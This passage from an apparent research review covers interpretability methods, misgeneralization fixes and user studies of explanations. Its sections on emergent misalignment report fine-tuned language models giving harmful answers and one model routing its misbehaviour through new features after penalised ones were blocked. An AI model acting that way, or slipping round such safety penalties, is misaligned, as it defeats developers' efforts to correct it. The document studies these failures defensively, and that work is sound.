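An ablation can also make a component look unimportant when a backup component is compensating for it. The backup may then fail on new inputs, as Li and colleagues suspected in their bracket networks. Some heads in those networks also changed roles on new strings, so an explanation can correctly identify a component and still be wrong about what it does on new data.

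Researchers rarely recover a whole circuit, so an explanation that matches a model on one sample may not match it on another. Suppose, for illustration, that the parts they have found reproduce the model's answers on all short documents, which make up 95% of the sample, and on none of the long ones. If 60% of the documents the model later handles are long, the explanation's match rate falls from 95% to 40%. The missing parts are also likely to matter most on unusual inputs, because researchers are more likely to notice parts that matter on common ones.

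### Wrong and incomplete explanations

An explanation is wrong if it describes something the network doesn't do, and incomplete if it describes something the network does but omits other parts of the mechanism or the conditions under which the description applies. The explanation based on the direction in the three-unit network is wrong because the network never uses that direction to pass on *x*. The web-text SAE gives an incomplete account of refusal because it finds a real feature for harmful words but misses the more specific one. Rewording an explanation can also change its category. For example, "this feature detects mentions of living rooms" is wrong, but "this feature detects the English phrase" is consistent with the tests.

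A wrong explanation can mislead its user on familiar inputs as well as new ones. Suppose a company removes the direction that supposedly carries a model's bias. If the bias depends on another part of the model, the model will still be biased, but the company will have a reason to stop looking for the problem. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake, and the company will have to discard the explanation and start again.

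An incomplete explanation can be reliable within its range, and its main danger is that the user doesn't know where that range ends. A moderator who relied on the living-room feature would get good results in English but no warning when the first French text arrived, because the feature would be inactive, as it is on text about something else. Researchers can often extend an incomplete explanation once someone notices the gap, as Kissane and colleagues did by training on chat data.

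If a simplified network fails where the original succeeds, a developer might reject a good policy or retrain it unnecessarily. The opposite error is usually worse, because the developer might deploy a policy in conditions it can't handle.

### Proposed standards

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should use an interpretation to evaluate a model only if the interpretation's claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if it specifies an intervention or test that could prove it wrong. It must identify a part of the network, state the effect of changing that part and give a clear criterion for failure. Many claims about steering don't meet this standard, because the same intervention works on some inputs and not on similar ones.

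A reproducible method finds the same mechanism when researchers repeat the analysis or slightly change the inputs. A predictive claim identifies which new inputs will cause failures before anyone tests them. Lee and colleagues consider prediction the strongest of these tests. For example, researchers could find the neuron in every repeat of the analysis and still need new kinds of sentences to tell whether it detects doctors or men.

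They rate four families of methods. One is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, before it gives its answer.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
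| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are a position paper's judgements about broad categories, not experimental results. The "No" for SAEs on reproducibility fits the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, but the older SAE design was more stable. The "Yes" for probes also needs qualifying, because a probe can give the same result every time on familiar data and then fail when the data shifts, as the last-token probes of Huang and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

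The living-room feature shows what the proposal would change. Another language model had labelled it "mentions of living rooms", based on examples of text that activated it. Under the proposed standards, researchers might claim that the feature is active whenever a text mentions a living room, in any language, and specify that an AUROC below 0.9 in a new language would count against the claim. The French translation would then have refuted the claim, and the researchers could have limited it to English before anyone relied on it in other languages. A second team could also check whether SAEs trained from other random seeds contain the same feature.

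## Interventions that change what a policy relies on

Once researchers know which cue a policy depends on, they can try to make it depend on something else, and several groups have done this. It is hard to tell whether they needed to look inside the network, because more varied training data often fixes the same problem.

### Varying the training environment

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) evaluated SYMPOL's decision trees in a grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is on a certain square of the agent's 3 × 3 view. The trained policy solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.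 It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal.

When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. They then retrained it with both in random positions. Under the new tree, the agent identifies the goal and walks into it, and the retrained policy solves the randomised layouts. The paper shows this on example layouts but gives no success rates.

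The fix was more varied training, and anyone who had randomised the layouts from the start wouldn't have needed to read the tree. From the tree, the researchers learned why they should randomise and what to vary. But the grid world's designers built it to test for misgeneralization, so the problem was relatively easy to find.

Readable policies can also perform worse. SYMPOL's average reward in the grid world was 0.939, close to an ordinary network's 0.951, but in a spacecraft-landing game it scored −57 and the network scored 241. The usual alternative is to train a network and then fit a tree that imitates it. Those trees scored even lower in the landing game, at −150 and −197, so the researchers would have learned little about the network by reading one.

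### Training methods that find the hard cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to remove proxy goals without identifying them. In ordinary training, called domain randomisation, the levels come at random from a fixed distribution, and those that would penalise their maze-running mouse for always going to the corner may be rare. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels on which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. The aim is to find the policy π that minimises

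max over Λ of *G*(π, Λ),

where Λ is a mix of levels and *G* is the regret on that mix. Against this adversary, a mouse that ignores the cheese meets level after level with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on any mix of the available levels.

Real training only approximates this objective. The researchers compared methods in three maze games, varying the share of training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy. With domain randomisation, the agent needed these levels to make up about 10% of training to learn the true goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share they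 tried, down to 0.001%.

That version calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible. The practical substitute is to estimate it as the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. In one game, using this estimate made the more flexible of the two adversaries do worse than domain randomisation. The mouse in that game collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the mouse rarely gets a high score by luck, so the estimate is too low and the mouse seems to have already mastered the level.

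Regret-based training also needs a source of levels that separate the cheese from the corner. When the original distribution contained none, an adversary that could only replay levels never found any. An adversary that edited levels could still succeed, but only if its edits could separate the two. So a designer has to let the right feature vary, and an interpretation of the policy could help them choose it.

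Interpreting a policy's behaviour may be enough to find what to change. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 300 recorded runs of a maze agent, but no access to the agent's internals. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the runs didn't show whether the agent was seeking the cheese or its location, and it suggested moving the cheese.

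Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that they could not train on the new mazes directly, though they acknowledge that doing so would be the straightforward solution. They recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, asked GPT-4 which run it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on the answers. The agent then spent the last third of its training in the original mazes with this new reward. Compared with ordinary training, its reward in the test mazes was higher for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear and the same for three. The new reward didn't help when the cheese was always in the same square, presumably because the agent never saw a case where going to the corner was wrong.

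### Deleting a cue from a classifier

Sometimes varied data are unavailable because every training example contains both the right cue and the wrong one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) built such a case by training a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only professional biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier was based on the small language model Pythia-70M.

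Their method, SHIFT, has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person look at each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still missing.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the gender column of the table, 50% means the output is unrelated to gender.

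| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. SHIFT removed most of that dependence by deleting features, and retraining on the same biased data then brought overall accuracy up to that of a classifier trained on balanced labels. The balanced classifier was still slightly more accurate on the worst-performing group.

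To check the human judgements, Marks and colleagues also deleted the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. Overall accuracy was the same as with the human judgements, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. Deleting 55 ordinary neurons chosen with the balanced data raised overall accuracy only to 75.5%. The neurons were also nearly impossible to interpret, so a person couldn't have chosen which ones to delete.

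SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted cue beforehand, but everyone involved here knew that it was gender. A person might not recognise a more unusual cue as irrelevant, and the SAE might not have a feature for it, since SAEs miss many concepts.

Later studies support the deletion step more than the human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and improved biased classifiers built on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. SAEs that scored well without the judge's filter generally also scored well with it (correlation 0.81). *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gained a further 1.7% in accuracy with SAEs specialised for the subject, but it chose the features using the balanced data, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

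### Blocking unwanted features during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can change behaviour far outside the subject of that dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

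Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning to control such effects. They identified directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and projected them out during fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the task without those concepts. They reported ten times fewer misaligned answers, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the trained task.

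Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of a projection. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice and looked for SAE features whose activity had changed. They kept a feature only if steering with it could make the original model misbehave and steering against it could make the fine-tuned model behave better. This left 20 features in layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

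ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²,

where *z* is a feature's activity in the model being trained, *z*₀ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the form for features that rise with misalignment. For those that fall, *z* and *z*₀ change places.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no other effect, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence near its original level.

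Penalising the same 20 features also worked for six other kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. Across all six, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.1%. Since the "task" here is to keep giving the bad advice, this measure tests whether the penalty stops misbehaviour from spreading without also stopping the model from learning what it was supposed to learn. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity changed, had little or only partial effect, so it was worth testing what the features cause.

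With more passes through the training data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to look for the cause. They took a model whose misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's for each word it wrote. The misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through the penalised layer. They searched that layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour, which the model had apparently learned to use in place of the penalised ones. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

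### Compared with adding ordinary data

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty balanced safety and task performance better than four other defences, but none of the four involved adding good examples to the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested that approach in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

One of their defences, preventive steering, uses a persona vector, which is a steering direction for a character trait. The researchers calculate it from answers in which the model acts out the trait and answers in which it acts out the opposite. They add the "evil" vector while the model trains and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to encode it.

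The researchers compared this with mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless conversations, chosen either at random or by a score. An answer scores high if models deliberately made misaligned give it a much lower probability than the aligned model does. The score uses only the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't require interpreting their internals. The researchers also removed refusals from the selected data.

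The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad code, legal, medical or security advice. The last column is for a smaller model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Average fall in misalignment on unrelated questions | Misaligned answers on the trained legal task | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.7% | 90.7% |
| Preventive steering | 96.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% to 66.0% |
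| Random extra data | about 87% | 21.2% | 91.3% |
| Selected extra data | 94.3% | 21.7% | |

On unrelated questions, steering and selected data did about equally well. Steering gave more coherent answers but stopped the model from learning most of the legal task. In mathematics, where the model scored 66.3% before training, steering removed the whole benefit of training. This may be because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which the added vector distorts.

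Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected data is currently the best defence overall. Each Qwen2.5-7B score comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods there mean little. The mathematics scores are averages over three runs. Neither study compared the feature penalty directly with selected data, and a company would need that comparison to choose between them.

### Predicting the effect of training data

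Persona vectors may be more useful for deciding what to train on. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), who introduced them, proposed scoring a dataset before using it. For each question in the data, they take the model's activations on the training answer, subtract its activations on its own answer, and measure how far the difference points along the trait's vector. A high average suggests that the data would push the model towards that trait. Without the subtraction, some questions would score high whatever the answer was.

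They reported that these scores helped predict which datasets would change a trait and could also flag individual examples. In a related test, how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the matching trait. Correlations with other traits were often high too, ranging from 0.34 to 0.86. A large movement is therefore better evidence that the model's character has changed than of which trait has changed.

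*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found something similar in 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. For each copy, the researchers measured the average change in internal values on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of each change lay along one direction shared by all the copies. This direction seems to reflect fine-tuning in general.

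This makes opposite traits hard to tell apart. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosine similarity. For two opposite traits, the similarity would be 0.52² − (1 − 0.52²), or about −0.46, if 52% of each change's length were shared and the rest pointed in exactly opposite directions. Of six groupings of traits found in the models' behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the internal values more clearly than expected by chance.

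*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) proposes tracking a model's position along trait directions throughout training, using 115 neutral prompts at each checkpoint. If fine-tuning moves every model in a common direction, harmless training could also set off any alarm based on these directions. Subtracting the movement that harmless training produces would be a sensible precaution.

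A simpler predictor that uses no named traits may also work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tries to predict how aligned a model's answer to each test question will be after fine-tuning, using the model's activations along 150 random directions before fine-tuning. A trait vector should outperform such a predictor before anyone credits the vector's success to the trait.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses vectors for 240 traits to adjust the reward during training, which makes the vectors part of the training objective. Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed that a model under this kind of training pressure can learn to produce the same behaviour in another way.

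### Steering while the model runs

Steering a finished model needs no retraining, and researchers can turn it off at any time. Its main weakness is that it works unevenly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested many concepts and found that the same vector had very different effects on different inputs, and pushed the answer the wrong way for some of them.

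An average can hide the questions on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a vector raises the model's preference for the desired answer by 2 units on 70 questions out of 100 and lowers it by 1 unit on the other 30. The average effect is +1.1 units, even though the vector made the model's preference worse on nearly a third of the questions.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to biases unrelated to the concept. Their test questions offered two labelled options, and some vectors also pushed the model towards a particular label. A vector can pick up a shortcut from the examples used to make it, just as a policy can. Most vectors worked about as well when the researchers changed the prompt, but the vectors for several concepts became unreliable after reasonable rewording.

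Later work has chosen vectors more carefully. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested each feature in both directions, then compared features at the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers below a limit such as 10%. This rules out features that seem to suppress bad behaviour only because they make the text incoherent. It doesn't guarantee a consistent effect across inputs, and their best version of run-time steering still gave a worse balance of safety and task performance than the training penalty. Kaczér and colleagues make a rougher comparison, across different models and tests. They cite earlier work in which steering SAE features after training removed about 85% of general misalignment, against about 95% for the better defences during training.

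Steering directions may at least persist through further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from unfinished models. A vector from the first 0.22% of one model's initial training was still largely effective in the finished chat model. This result doesn't show that the vector works on every input.

### Asking for help

Even if a policy can't be repaired, an agent using it might still be able to detect when it is likely to fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a mentor agent on levels where the coin had been moved. The first agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels and could ask the mentor to choose its next action.

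The agent asked for help whenever a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using ordinary levels, so that they could compare methods at the same rate of asking. Five measures based on the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action, all helped it collect more coins than it did alone.

But the agent asked at the wrong time. It seldom asked when it saw the coin in the middle of a level, and asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has no reason to be uncertain before it reaches that goal.

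Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which measures how unusual an input is compared with those in training. They applied it to the raw image and to the internal values in the agent's second-to-last layer. Both versions did better than the action probabilities, and the one using internal values did better than the one using the image. Neither clearly beat asking the mentor for help at random moments, which also did significantly better than the action probabilities. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some arrive while the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

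To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more networks on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. Both were far more successful than the other methods. The network given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The network given only the agent's internal values asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

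Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all, but the evidence is only suggestive. Asking near ledges worked very well, so the network may have learned to do that without needing the coin, which would be another case of shortcut learning. The researchers also looked at only one late layer, and an earlier one could carry information that the agent discards before choosing an action. Langosco and colleagues found that similar agents collected the moved coin slightly more often than they would have by accident, which implies some sensitivity to it. Training a probe on each layer to predict the coin's position would be a more direct test.

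If the layers that a warning system reads don't represent the coin, no threshold will make the warning arrive on time. The system would have to read the image or an earlier layer, or the agent would need training that requires it to keep track of the coin.

### When understanding beat more varied data

SHIFT is the clearest success for interpretation. Its biased dataset contained no example that could separate profession from gender, yet judging 67 features helped almost as much as a balanced set of labels. The repair of the Sokoban network also supports interpretation, because it needed only stronger connections and no new training levels.

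Where varied training data were easy to get, they usually worked as well as interpretability-based interventions or better. SYMPOL's policy recovered after training on new layouts. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent miss it much less often, and nobody had to examine the agent. For emergent misalignment, adding only 5% more data, made up of ordinary conversations, interfered less with learning than a persona vector did.

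The two approaches also work together. Varied data help only if they vary the right thing, and an interpretation can show what that is, as SYMPOL's tree did. However, GPT-4 identified the same kind of problem from recordings of a maze agent, so looking inside the network isn't always necessary.

None of these studies compares the two approaches for the same amount of effort. For SHIFT, researchers could add balanced biographies to the biased set a few at a time until a classifier trained on them did as well as the edited one. Judging 67 features would not be worth the effort if 20 labelled examples were enough, but it would be if the classifier needed thousands.

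## Studies of whether explanations help people foresee failure

In SHIFT, the researchers who developed the method also judged which features to delete. The person who decides where to deploy a policy usually has less time and didn't build the tools. An accurate explanation may still leave that person unable to foresee a failure. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation by comparing the predictions of people who received it with those of people who received a different explanation or none.

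### Predicting a policy's next action

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a policy will do in a given situation. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the simulatability of readable policies without human participants. It uses the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the size of the policy's code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two kinds of effort can differ, because a large decision tree takes a long time to read but each decision follows only one path through it.

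Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as plain Python code that performs one operation at a time, so that they could compare different types of policy fairly. Before this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, which contradicts earlier studies with people. They report that the scores after this step led to conclusions similar to those of the earlier studies.

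One of their examples plays Mountain Car, a game in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. If *x* is the car's position and *v* its velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

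Anyone with a calculator can predict each of the policy's actions. At *x* = −0.5 and *v* = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. If the car is moving right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right.

Predicting whether the car gets out of the valley is much harder, because it requires working out the car's new position and velocity after every push. If a heavy load slowed the car down, the formulas would stay the same, and a person who predicted every action correctly could still fail to foresee that the car gets stuck. The proxies also don't measure whether people understand the variables. Position and velocity appear in the code as `s[0]` and `s[1]`. Using their real names would make the policy easier to understand but increase its size in bytes.

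### Clips of an agent in unusual states

People can see where an agent's actions lead by watching it, but they cannot watch everything it does. Critical-state summaries therefore select the moments when the policy strongly favors one action over the others. HIGHLIGHTS, a similar method, selects video clips of important moments and filters them for variety.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021) that such summaries reveal little about how an agent will behave under distribution shift, because they show what it does in its training environment. Suppose an agent always starts in the top-left room of a four-room grid and has learned to reach the goal from there. It takes almost the same route every time, so no selection of clips will show what it would do in a room it never enters.

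Their own method creates new clips in three steps:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy move the agent somewhere it wouldn't normally go.
3. Return control to the agent and record what it does.

Frost and colleagues assumed that all reachable states were equally likely after deployment, and they wrote the second policy by hand to pick a reachable state at random and go to it. Moving the agent there step by step guarantees that the new state is reachable, while placing it at random could create a situation that never occurs.

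The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched 10 clips of one type and then did one of two tasks. In the first, they saw the agent start in a different room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach the goal.

| Clips shown | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
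|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unusual states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The improvement on the first task was statistically significant, with 10 people per group. But guessing would score 33.3%, so people who saw the unusual states barely beat chance. The other groups did much worse than chance, probably because the ordinary clips misled them. Those clips showed the agent succeeding, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeds. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere.

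On the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, higher than any group.

The method also has limits that testing more participants would not remove. It can't show states that are unreachable in the training environment, and it probably won't help if the whole environment works differently, for example if every floor becomes slippery.

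*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request the clips they want to see by choosing conditions from menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. To test it, the researchers built a faulty driving agent from two policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to identify this trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

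Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. ASQ-IT users scored an average of 1.88 out of 3 and HIGHLIGHTS users 1.4, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. How the students reached their answers is more informative than the scores. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users suggested the right trigger after seeing two example clips, but three later abandoned it for a vaguer one. HIGHLIGHTS didn't let them request clips that would rule out the alternatives. One said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because the task was to refute an idea.

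ASQ-IT searches existing recordings, so it can't show a situation the agent has never been in. Adding clips made with Frost and colleagues' method would partly solve this.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

People can only ask about a trigger they think of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether common explanation methods reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. It used image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds.

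The researchers planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared with only one class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They called a network faulty if this changed its answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if every such rate was below 10%.

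They tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Attribution maps**, produced by four different methods.
- **TCAV**, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- **Influence functions**, which rank the training images by how much they affect the network's performance on a given image.

The researchers scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. A score above 0.75 means high similarity, and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. On hand X-rays with the tag, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81, so a user who suspected the tag could confirm it. With the blurred background, the methods scored only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms. Maps from normal networks, which didn't use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map for the tag.

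A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps that faulty and normal networks produced for such images. The similarity was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the problem, though by their own scale three of the methods' maps differed considerably. But a user usually has only one network, with no normal version for comparison.

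TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks. Influence functions could reveal all three shortcuts, but only if the user started from an image that contained the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and asked everyone whether they would recommend the classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers.

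| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, attribution maps and TCAV seem to have made people more hesitant about it, which helps but might not stop a deployment. Influence functions made people equally hesitant about both networks.

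*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a different way to score them. A score can show that explanations contain evidence of a shortcut, but a study with people is still needed to test whether users notice it.

### Explanations that raise trust more than accuracy

Language models can explain their answers in words that are easy to read, but these explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations improve simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answers. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, with or without its explanation, and then predicted its answer to a modified question.

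With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth don't report whether the difference is statistically significant. People did worst when the new question reversed an assumption of the original, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king and asking whether the president would visit Berlin. On these questions they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Some said the explanation didn't cover the changed condition.

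Replacing the participants with language models would have given a much more favourable result. Explanations improved the accuracy of two language-model judges by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so most of them couldn't check the answers themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

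| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports this. People shown full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and were as accurate overall as people shown arguments on both sides. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance.

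People's ratings of the explanations are clearer evidence of misplaced trust, because finding an explanation helpful was a poor guide to whether the model's answer was correct. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were right.

Experts can also trust a model too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts used a concept bottleneck model. Those who saw its predicted concepts but didn't correct them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 11% of cases. Experts who corrected the concepts agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time and were more accurate. For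 lay participants, by contrast, seeing the concepts raised both agreement with the model and accuracy.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people judge explanations with deliberately flawed reasoning. Their trust in an explanation depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. They noticed contradictions and invented facts more readily than missing steps. This matters under distribution shift because an explanation that leaves out the conditions under which it applies has the kind of flaw people are least likely to notice.

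### Small samples, lay participants and chosen shifts

Most of these studies are too small to detect modest benefits. In Frost and colleagues' second task, for example, accuracy was 63% with random clips and 69% with unusual states. A study would need about 1,000 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Theirs had about 200, and answers from the same person aren't independent, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that seeing unusual states was useless.

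Many participants were also unlike the people who decide whether to deploy a policy. Frost and colleagues suggest repeating their study with developers, who could spend longer learning how the agent behaves. Experts might make better use of an explanation, but experts and lay people had opposite results in the concept study, so findings from one group may not apply to the other.

The experimenters also chose the failures. Amitai and colleagues' trigger combined a lane with a position relative to another car, and their menus offered both. If the trigger had been glare from the sun, participants could not have expressed it in a query. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts that they could measure, and half the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, far more than many deployed systems would produce. These studies can show that people can find a particular failure with a particular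 tool, but not how often they would find the failures that arise in practice. In a stricter test, a second team would choose the shift after the first had finished designing the explanations.

None of these studies gave participants SAE features, activation patching results or an account of a network's circuits, so they don't show whether such findings would help someone decide where to deploy a policy. They also didn't compare participants with people who spent the same time testing the policy themselves.

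## Evidence from large language models and agents in use

Researchers at companies that build language models can examine the models' internals. At Anthropic, a detailed account of one skill led to a prediction about a model the company sells.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length

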